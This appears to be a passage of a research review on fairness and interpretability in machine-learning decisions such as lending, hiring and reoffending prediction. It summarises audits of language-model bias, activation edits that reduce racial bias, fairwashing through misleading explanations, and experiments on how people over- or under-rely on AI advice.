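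The apparent trade-off also depends on the model that researchers start from. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training, if carefully tuned, could match or beat methods designed for fairness. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique for making models more robust, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Methods that add a penalty for unfairness during training had clearer trade-offs. A developer with a badly tuned model may therefore be able to improve both fairness and accuracy before having to trade one for the other.

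*Fairness Mediator* (2025) describes a method that weakens stereotyped associations by changing a language model's internal activity. The method had almost no effect on scores in MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, while the most effective rival method lowered them by 1.83% on average. This shows that a developer can reduce stereotypes without damaging a model's general knowledge. However, MMLU does not test how well a model judges loan or job applications, so these scores are little evidence of how much accuracy the same model would lose if it were made fairer at those tasks.

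### Simple models and complex ones

People who defend opaque models often say that simpler ones are less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that choosing an interpretable model, in medicine and elsewhere, may sometimes mean accepting lower accuracy, and that it is better to face this trade-off than to rely on post-hoc explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the trade-off always exists. She argues that it is often absent when the data are structured and each feature is meaningful on its own, such as a person's age or number of late payments.

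One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors and is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. She compares it with a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County. This is a weak test because COMPAS's designers did not build it with machine learning, but Rudin also cites research in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

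Interpretability can also improve accuracy by helping people repair their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from records that included repair notes and cable accounts from the 1890s. On fixed data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team made larger gains when it could see what a model was doing, correct the data and retrain the model.

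Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. A person can see which heads the network treats as similar, but not fully why, so it is less interpretable than three written rules.

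In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both sides' claims on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed a school could tutor a quarter of its students and tax assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses. The table gives the best result on each measure.

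| | Overall accuracy | Precision in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Students, opaque models | 89% | 77% |
| Students, interpretable models | 88% | 77% |
| Houses, opaque models | 89% | 85% |
| Houses, interpretable models | 88% | 78% |

The overall accuracy results support Rudin in both cases. But assessors who could visit only the highest-scoring quarter of houses would make 70 more correct visits in every 1,000 with the best opaque model. The type of interpretable model also mattered on the student data, where a decision tree had a precision of only 58% but logistic regression matched the best opaque model. Bell and colleagues used standard interpretable models. Rudin says good ones often take more expertise and computing time to build, so extra work might have narrowed the gap for houses.

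Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each person one interpretable and one opaque model. Participants tried to predict a model's output for a student or house, and to name the feature that most affected its output. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models than with the opaque ones. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top or one near the bottom mattered most, even though the instructions indicated otherwise.

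This is good evidence that a simple model is not automatically easy to understand. It is weaker evidence that opaque models are just as good for checking decisions, because someone can guess a model's output correctly without knowing whether its reasons are sound. Participants also saw a different opaque model from the one with 85% precision. Theirs was a random forest whose precision for houses was 78%, the same as the decision tree's.

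### Why many models tie, and how to choose among them

When simple models match complex ones, the reason is often model multiplicity, which means that many different models predict about equally well. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried seven kinds of model on credit records from FICO. The models' average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the most accurate was an interpretable one. But the models relied on different information. Scrambling one feature, an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, increased one model's measured error by 18% and another's by 1%.

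Rudin and colleagues trace such ties partly to chance:

1. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one of them loses her job. No model can predict this from the files.
2. The more outcomes depend on chance, the more a model's measured accuracy varies between samples of borrowers, and the easier it is for a complicated model to fit accidents in the old records.
3. An analyst who notices this problem switches to simpler models.
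4. Among these simpler models, a larger share performs about as well as the best one.

Rudin and colleagues make this argument mainly for tabular data with uncertain outcomes. It applies much better to predicting loan repayment or reoffending than to classifying photographs, because there is little uncertainty about what a clear picture of a sparrow shows.

Equally accurate models can treat groups very differently, as Model 1 and Model 2 did with men and women. They can also disagree about many individuals. Those two models each made wrong predictions for 100 of 1,000 borrowers, so they would disagree about 200 people if they had no mistakes in common. An applicant's loan may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender picked. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that a person's prediction would change if the lender picked another of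 these models, and offers methods for finding the fairest of them.

To search for a better model, an analyst finds the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach and decides how much extra error to accept. She lists or samples the models within that limit, calculates the fairness and size of each, chooses one, and tests it on new data. Programs can do this in minutes for small decision trees. One search of the COMPAS data found 1,365 trees within its error limit. The result can also matter in court, where a fairer model with similar accuracy may count as a less discriminatory alternative.

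When there are too many models to list, a program can search directly for the most extreme ones. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* for scorecards that predict credit-card default in Taiwan. They trained the scorecards on samples of 500 people and considered only those with almost the lowest possible error. The scorecard at one extreme predicted default 16 percentage points more often for women than for men, and the one at the other extreme predicted it 6 points more often for men. A lender that ignored fairness could have ended up with a gap anywhere in this range.

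When scorecards were limited to 9 factors instead of 15, none was accurate enough to qualify. When Langlade and colleagues allowed somewhat more error, the qualifying scorecards disadvantaged women by 0.9 to 12.4 points. They conclude that scorecards this simple and accurate inevitably disadvantage women. But the 0.9 is an average over five samples with a standard deviation of almost 11 points, so a fair scorecard may well have existed in some samples. Flow charts whose branches could rejoin also kept a wide range of options, even with only four questions.

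The result also depends on how fairness is measured. In American income data, scorecards with fewer than 20 factors always predicted high incomes less often for women than for men, but some could identify high-income women at least as often as high-income men.

Choosing among existing models is not always enough to avoid a large racial disparity. In the detailed analysis of the Kansas programme, every model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had one until they changed the thresholds.

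A lender could also combine the two types of model, using simple rules for clear cases and an opaque model for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, found that such systems can give some groups far fewer interpretable decisions than others. On the COMPAS data, African-American defendants were generally the group that received far fewer. Limiting the gap during training shrank it considerably and barely changed accuracy.

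### From trade-offs between models to trade-offs between values

Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a choice between the values behind them, because a less accurate model need not lead to less accurate decisions, and giving up some of a model's accuracy can even promote both values. Fazelpour's example of conflating the two is a 2021 argument by Babic and co-authors that accuracy may matter most in diagnosis, while a hospital allocating scarce resources might accept a less accurate model because interpretability makes the procedure fairer.

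One reason is that a model may become less accurate about the recorded outcome but more accurate about what people care about, as with the villagers' health records. Fazelpour's example is past spending on care, which understates the needs of Black patients. Fazelpour therefore argues that people who see an apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness should check the data before deciding how much accuracy to give up. The same caution applies to results that show no conflict. The Kansas model predicted whether someone would return to jail, which depends on policing as well as mental health, so equal recall for jail bookings may not mean equal recall for people who need care.

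Measures of interpretability can fail to serve their purpose in the same way. A developer might choose a small decision tree to win people's trust, but Fazelpour cites research in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple tree had produced them.

Another reason is that people often make the final decision. Suppose Model A is right about 63 of 70 employees and 27 of 30 self-employed people who apply for loans, while Model B is right about 68 of the employees but only 17 of the self-employed. Model A is more accurate, by 90% to 85%. But if a loan officer who is right about 27 of the 30 self-employed applicants decides their cases herself, the lender is still right 90% of the time with Model A and 95% with Model B. The less accurate model now gives the better result because most of its mistakes were about applicants the officer judges well. This works only if she knows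 which cases to take over, and a more interpretable model might help her learn that.

Conditions also change after a test. Rodolfa and colleagues tested their models on later periods, and a four-month field trial in San Jose confirmed the accuracy of the housing model. Most of the other experiments used fixed sets of old data. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a model could do well in a test and fail when a hospital bought new equipment.

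Fazelpour notes that a new version of a model may be more accurate overall but worse in the cases where staff had learned to rely on it. Keeping the model's behaviour familiar may reduce its accuracy somewhat in tests but still lead to better decisions. Gains in fairness can also reverse over time if borrowers whom a bank approved to achieve parity later default.

Fazelpour does not claim that hard choices between values disappear, and his argument also limits what anyone can conclude from an accurate and fair model. In Kansas, if outreach workers found it harder to reach the Black people among the 500 on the list, help would still be unequal despite the model's equal recall.

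## Tests of finding and removing discrimination without interpreting the model

Krishnan's claim that organisations can prevent discrimination without interpreting their models covers four tasks: detecting a disparity between groups, finding its cause, correcting it, and proving that no discrimination remains. Tests from outside the model work well for detecting disparities and often for correcting them, but they are weaker at finding causes. Nobody can yet prove that a complex model does not discriminate, whether by testing it or by looking inside it.

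### Detecting a disparity

The simplest test is to compare outcomes by group, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. A lender needs only the model's outputs, what happened afterwards and each applicant's group, so it cannot make the comparison for a trait that nobody recorded, such as religion.

Small groups are harder to check. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in every group, and the test data include only 20 good borrowers who are disabled. The auditor then has about a 12% chance of finding no mistakes among them, and a 13% chance of finding at least four, a measured error rate of at least 20%.

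Checking one trait at a time can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose 100 younger women, 100 older women, 100 younger men and 100 older men are all good borrowers, and the model wrongly refuses 20 of the younger women, 20 of the older men and nobody else. The error rate is 10% for women, men, younger people and older people, so comparing the sexes and then the age groups would show no difference. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls this *fairness gerrymandering*.

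An auditor who can run the model on new cases avoids these problems by writing pairs of applications that differ in one trait and counting how often the decision changes. The method comes from audit studies of human employers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a well-known one from 2004, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

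Language models are easy to test in this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 of them, each tested on 24,024 paired job applications. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 percentage points. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a similar test with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the applicant with the White-sounding name.

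However, a good result holds only for the conditions tested. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models that screened candidates whose names suggested their race and sex. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With little other context, the models showed almost no bias, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. In Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

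It was hard to predict when a gap would appear. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read a description of Meta and answered yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but in a test that used an older Claude model, bias returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. The direction of a bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts the many studies in which models favoured women with one in which ChatGPT followed the gendered wording of job advertisements. Newer models may behave differently, but an auditor would still have to test them under the conditions in which employers use them.

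Software can widen the search for discrimination. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggest traits that might affect a decision. For each trait, their program then wrote pairs of applications that differed in that trait, ran them through seven models, and checked whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. It reported only traits that the models rarely gave as reasons.

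The program found hidden preferences for women and for minority applicants in hiring, lending and university admissions. It also found preferences that earlier researchers had not looked for. Three models approved more loans for people who seemed proficient in English, and two did so for people who wrote formally. One hiring model favored candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

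To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a secret bias in 40 cases, and the program reported 34 of them. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the trait as a reason the model had given. This is good evidence that outside tests can find planted discrimination. But no second team looked for the same biases inside the model, so the experiment does not show which approach works better. The program also can't test a trait unless the language model suggests it.

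Reading a model can reveal a factor that nobody thought to test. In 2015, Caruana and co-authors described a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Comparing error rates would not have exposed the problem, since the model's predictions matched the records. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" on a patient's file would have exposed it, but somebody would first have had to suspect asthma. A doctor reading a list of the model's factors could notice the problem without suspecting it beforehand.

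An auditor can therefore detect a disparity between groups she already has in mind without interpreting the model, but interpretation can suggest what else to test. It helps less with a language model, which has no short list of factors to read.

### Finding the cause

A matched test can show that a name changed a decision without showing why, though further tests may rule out some explanations. Karvonen and Marks tested whether models favoured Black and female candidates because Meta's description of its culture praised diversity. When they deleted that praise, the gaps between groups stayed about the same size, which eliminated one possible cause but did not identify another.

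Asking the model for its reasons does little to reveal discrimination. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but none of its written reasoning cited either as a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two loan applications with identical finances, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, giving the applicant's debts as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Anyone who read only one of these answers would probably have found it reasonable.

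SHAP, a popular and more formal tool, divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added to different combinations of the others. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, trained a model to imitate COMPAS's ratings and found that race contributed 0.05 to its output on average. When they shuffled the race column, the contribution fell to 0.01.

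A contribution close to zero does not guarantee demographic parity, although Jain and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. If a lender deletes sex from its data, sex contributes nothing to any score, yet the model may still refuse far more women because it penalises part-time work. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* that knowing that a model used race or sex is little help in judging its fairness, since other features are often correlated with these traits and the right standard depends on the use.

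Ziosi, Watson and Floridi (2024), in *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias*, separate three questions that such tools can address. For the lender they would be:

- Is sex associated with refusals?
- Would changing an applicant's sex change the outcome?
- Would this particular woman have got the loan if she had been a man?

The second and third questions are about causes, and some tools for answering them require the user to supply a diagram of what causes what. For example, the lender has to decide whether being a woman made a career break more likely, in which case changing an applicant's sex should also change her work history. Information about the model cannot settle this, because it is a question about society. Ziosi and colleagues mention intensive policing, which might cause both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Even if a model that uses both to predict crime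 is easy to read, a reader might miss their common cause.

Even finding where a language model represents a trait can be difficult. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race in Gemma 3 using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool meant to split a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. The features that differed most between Black and White applicants had no evident connection to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their version of the tool was too coarse.

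To find a cause, the lender needs some insight into what the model relies on. It can often get this by rerunning the model with altered inputs, though an interpretable model makes this easier. Either way, the lender also needs to know why the inputs the model relies on differ between groups.

### Correcting a disparity

Developers can correct a disparity at three points. They can change the data, for instance by giving some records more weight. They can make the model satisfy a fairness requirement as it learns. Or they can adjust its outputs without changing the model. Jain and colleagues note that adjusting the outputs requires no knowledge of the model's training or internals.

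An invented example shows how a threshold correction works. A lender refuses everyone with a risk score of 50 or more. It tests its scoring model on 500 men and 500 women, and 100 people in each group default.

| Score | Men who repaid | Men who defaulted | Women who repaid | Women who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 380 | 30 | 340 | 20 |
| 50 to 59 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 or more | 10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

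With the same threshold for men and women, the lender wrongly refuses 20 of the 400 good male borrowers (5%) and 60 of the 400 good female borrowers (15%). It misses 30% of the men who default and 20% of the women who do. If it raises the threshold for women to 60, it also approves the 50 women in the middle row. It then wrongly refuses 5% of good borrowers and misses 30% of defaulters in each group.

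Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 90% because scores in the fifties overstated women's risk. Only 10 of the 50 women with those scores defaulted, compared with 20 of the 30 men. If the scores had been calibrated, separate thresholds would generally have made the lender's decisions worse on average.

The lender did this without looking inside the model, but it now needs to know each applicant's sex and treats men and women with the same score differently. The correction also leaves the original fault in place. Suppose women's scores were too high because the model treats a career break as a year of missed payments, which adds 25 points. A woman who should have scored 40 gets 65, and the lender still refuses her. A man with a career break gets no help. A woman who never took a break, and whose score of 55 was correct, now gets a loan. The error rates are equal, but the lender is making up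 for mistakes about some women by being lenient to others.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) studies how a model can meet one standard of fairness by discriminating in another way. It starts with a lender whose past interest rates depended on race. Suppose, for example, that Black borrowers paid 8% and white borrowers with the same salary paid 6%, wherever they lived. Half of all borrowers live in the north of the city, where 80% are Black, and half live in the south, where 20% are Black. A model trained on these rates without race as an input will charge 7.6% in the north and 6.4% in the south. Removing race has made the rate depend on address, which it did not before. Grabowicz and colleagues call this *induced discrimination*.

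Their remedy is to include race during training, so that the model attributes the two-point difference to race and not to address. They then average over race before using the model:

$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,\hat{y}(x,z)$.

Here $x$ stands for everything else about the applicant, $z$ for race, $P(z)$ for the share of borrowers of each race, and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted interest rate. Everyone with this salary would pay 7%, whether in the north or the south.

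Grabowicz and colleagues compared this method with established ones that reweight the data, constrain the training or adjust the outputs. They first used artificial data, including a case where the protected trait had no effect on the outcome. The models with constrained training relied on a feature that was associated with the trait but irrelevant to the outcome. Using this feature let them meet the fairness requirement while making more use of a relevant one. The methods that reweighted the data or adjusted the outputs used the protected trait itself, and so treated people differently because of it.

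The pattern was similar on German credit records, American income data and the COMPAS data. Most of the established methods came closer to demographic parity than the new one, but they were significantly less accurate, and they either used the protected trait or changed the influence of features associated with it. The COMPAS result is weak evidence about the original records, because Grabowicz and colleagues had increased the racial bias by removing 500 Black defendants who did not reoffend. They also tested only simple models.

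These experiments show that a good result on an outcome measure can hide discrimination of another kind. They give less support to the view that auditors need interpretable models, because Grabowicz and colleagues measured the influence of each feature with SHAP and a similar method, which both work by running a model on altered inputs. People who think it fair to use a protected trait to undo a disparity would also reject part of the researchers' definition of discrimination. The researchers' method shares some of its rivals' practical limits. It needs data on the protected trait during training, and if salaries themselves reflect discrimination, the lender has to correct the salaries first.

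Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that looking inside a model can help to correct it. They edited four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, in three steps:

1. They ran a model on invented descriptions of people of different races and averaged its internal activity for each group. This activity is a long list of numbers at each stage of the calculation.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, after adjusting for how much each number usually varies. The result is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.
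3. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

For a single direction, the last step is

$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$,

where $v$ is the original activity, $u$ is the direction, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If the average for White candidates were at 6 and the average for Black candidates at 2, every candidate would move to 4.

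When these four models had only the written warnings against discrimination, racial gaps reached 11 points in the realistic tests. After the edit, gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from a separate set of invented texts, so this result suggests that the edit can work on stand-ins for race that nobody has listed.

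Removing the bias somewhat reduced the models' general abilities. One version of Gemma 3 fell from 73.2% to 69.5% on MMLU, a test of exam questions, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less. In settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who removed about half of the racial bias from two smaller models but found that their edits worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which covers both internal edits and prompts, reports that reducing one bias can make others worse. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit it.

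Karvonen and Marks also compared their edit mainly with warnings in the prompt, and did not test whether an employer could have done as well by adjusting the outputs. They did not find out why the models preferred Black and female candidates. They needed to know where a model represented race, but not how it reasoned about it. Interpretation in this limited sense helps correct a disparity, and it may be the best option when bias appears in conditions that nobody can list in advance, but the threshold example shows that it is not always necessary.

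### Proving the absence of discrimination

Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applicants, and it treated the two applicants in each pair almost identically. They then measured the average difference between the model's internal activity for Black and White applicants, multiplied this difference by up to 40, and added it to the activity for 32 approved applicants with White-sounding names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle stages of the calculation turned almost all of the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activity for refused Black applicants in the opposite direction rarely produced an approval. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect.

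The model had therefore kept information about race that could change its decisions, though it might not do so in ordinary use. A loan officer also knows what many names suggest about race and can disregard it, and a signal multiplied by 40 may be unlike anything a real application would produce. Results differed in other models. In Qwen 2.5 the intervention mainly affected applicants with Black-sounding names, and in Llama 3.1 it did not reliably change decisions. Still, Karvonen and Marks found that an ordinary company description could make an apparently fair model biased, so it would be unwise to treat the 1,500 pairs as proof of fairness.

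Explanations cannot supply the missing proof, because a company can present one that makes its model look fairer than it is, a practice researchers call *fairwashing*. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) studied simple models offered as explanations of complex ones. Some appeared less than half as unfair as the original model, yet matched more than 81% of its decisions on the COMPAS data and at least 90% on three other datasets.

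An explanation can disagree with a model on only a few decisions and still hide a large disparity. If a model refuses 125 of 500 women and 75 of 500 men, an explanation that refuses 100 of each could agree with it on 950 of the 1,000 decisions and show no gap. Aïvodji and colleagues found that misleading explanations also matched the model about as well for people outside the group they were made for, so checking the match on new cases would not expose them. Counting the model's own refusals would expose them, so in this situation an outside test is more trustworthy than an explanation.

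*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey, sketches a proof of a more general result, that no post-hoc method can certify that a model gives similar people the same reasons if the method sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Similar people can get the same outcome for different reasons. For example, two applicants might both get loans although the model counted debt more heavily against one of them because of her sex. For any post-hoc method limited to inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that would receive identical explanations, because the unfair one behaves fairly in every case the auditor tries and unfairly elsewhere.

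The survey also argues that the fairness of explanations cannot be determined from observational data, such as a lender's records, without causal assumptions. The records list only one sex for each applicant, so they do not show how the model would have explained its decision about a woman if she had been a man. An auditor could compare her with a man who has the same income and debts, but would have to assume that the two are alike in every other relevant way. An auditor who can run the model can change the applicant's sex on the form and get a new explanation, but must then decide whether to change other details that her sex may have affected, such as a career break.

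Despite this result, outside tests can set a measured limit on one kind of discrimination, which a post-hoc explanation cannot do. Suppose an auditor takes a random sample of 1,500 real applications, changes the applicant's sex on each, runs them through the model that the lender actually uses, and finds that no decision changes. She can then be about 95% confident that the change would alter fewer than 0.2% of decisions. This figure would no longer apply if the lender updated the model or began to receive different kinds of application, and it would not rule out discrimination through part-time work or career breaks.

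A stronger guarantee requires a model that people can read in full. An auditor can read a ten-line scorecard and establish that it does not use sex directly, whatever applications the lender receives in future, though its rules could still discriminate indirectly.

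## Experiments with people who decide with AI advice

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who uses it. In most high-risk decisions the model only gives advice, so its accuracy alone, Buijsman argues, does not determine how accurate the decisions will be. A loan officer may reject correct advice (*under-reliance*) or accept wrong advice (*over-reliance*), and either can leave her decisions no better than if she had worked alone. Buijsman makes this argument against people who defend opaque models by their results, because those results also depend on the officer.

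For a yes-or-no decision the relation is simple. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of its correct advice that the officer follows, and $c$ the share of its wrong advice that she overrides. Then

$\text{accuracy of the decisions} = af + (1-a)c$.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. An officer who overrides 5% of the correct advice from a 90% accurate model spoils 45 decisions in every 1,000, so she must correct 45 of the model's 100 mistakes to match its accuracy. With a 70% accurate model, she would spoil 35 decisions and need to correct only 35 of 300 mistakes.

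### Too little reliance and too much

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each of 16 reviews, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. They earned a 12-cent bonus for each correct decision. Those who saw only the predictions were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it.

Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that the model was right about exactly half of them, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. The experiment therefore cannot show that people under-relied on a much better system, as Buijsman suggests because the model was 86% accurate on its test data. It does show that people could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched answers 30% of the time when they were initially wrong and the model was right, and 28% of the time when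 they were initially right and the model was wrong.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a study of professionals, provides better evidence of under-reliance. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge whether job applicants' mathematical ability was above a set level. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI assistant that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and he told those with an assistant roughly how accurate it was. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, and only the last 32 counted towards the results.

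| Assistant | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion is that recruiters did worse with the 85% assistant than with the 75% one. The difference in plain accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that the instructions gave the assistants different descriptions as well as different numbers, saying that one had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so it is impossible to tell whether the wording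 or the numbers mattered.

The evidence for the effect on time is stronger. Dell'Acqua explains this effect by the effort that checking takes. Suppose that careful checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters think it worth the effort only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. They would check everything and make no mistakes if their assistant were right 75% of the time, but if it were right 85% of the time, they would accept its advice and be wrong 15% of the time. The recruiters in the experiment had less to gain from careful checking, since they were right only 72% of the time on their own.

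The recruiters' loss of accuracy matters more for Buijsman's argument. The AI's advice was right 85% of the time, but their decisions were right only 74% of the time. Even when Dell'Acqua had described the assistant as right in more than 99% of cases, they rejected its correct advice for 15% of the applicants. So a model's accuracy does not determine how accurate the final decisions are. Collins concludes that recruiters should be taken out of simple prediction tasks altogether, which Buijsman would not welcome. Removing people may suit a task in which only mathematical ability counts, but it suits decisions about loans or kidneys much less well.

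Experts can also over-rely on language models. Buijsman describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem that required context the model lacked, consultants who used it did 23% worse than unaided colleagues. Brief training did not help, as GPT-4 users who received it did 29% worse than the unaided group, compared with 16% for GPT-4 users who did not.

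### Whether explanations help people judge the advice

An officer who can see why the model recommended a refusal might know when to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words that had most influenced each verdict. People who saw the highlights switched from a wrong answer to a right one 39% of the time, compared with 30% for people who didn't, and were not significantly more likely to switch from right to wrong. This is one of the more favourable results for such displays, though final accuracy was only 56.3%. Buijsman cites several other studies in which showing the importance of each feature brought little or no improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and found that people were better at judging when to follow a model if they knew its accuracy than if they saw highlighted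 words.

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which can lead people to rely on them too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when the model cited sources or when its wrong explanations contained visible contradictions. The paper also describes a trial with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

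People who decide with AI advice can become more accurate without getting better at spotting mistakes, simply by following an accurate model more often. For example, suppose an officer accepts advice at random from a model that is right 90% of the time. If she accepts 95% of the advice instead of 90%, her accuracy rises from 82% to 86%, but she catches fewer mistakes. A gain of this kind may not show that people have learned to spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be chance.

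These results count against Krishnan's suggestion that people can reconcile their own judgement with a model's if they know which features it considered. Buijsman argues that they count less against explanation in general. In several of the studies, people who saw explanations could not predict the model's outputs any better, so they had probably not understood the model. This is a fair reply, but it also means the studies do not support the view that understanding would help.

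Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the advice unchecked. An explanation is little use if reading it takes as much work as the task, as when a reader has to study a long argument about a short passage. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. On harder ones they did, and they worked better when they were easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when correct answers earned more money.

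Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by looking for walls. A loan officer can't check a predicted default this way, because it hasn't happened yet, but she can check the facts behind the prediction. If she were shown "Three missed payments in March" with a link to the entries, she could find out in seconds whether the payments belong to someone else. She couldn't check that from "Payment history contributed 0.3 to the score". Consistent with this distinction, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the AI's explanations tended to say they relied on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

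Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to do this, such as making people wait for the AI's advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation and left them to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

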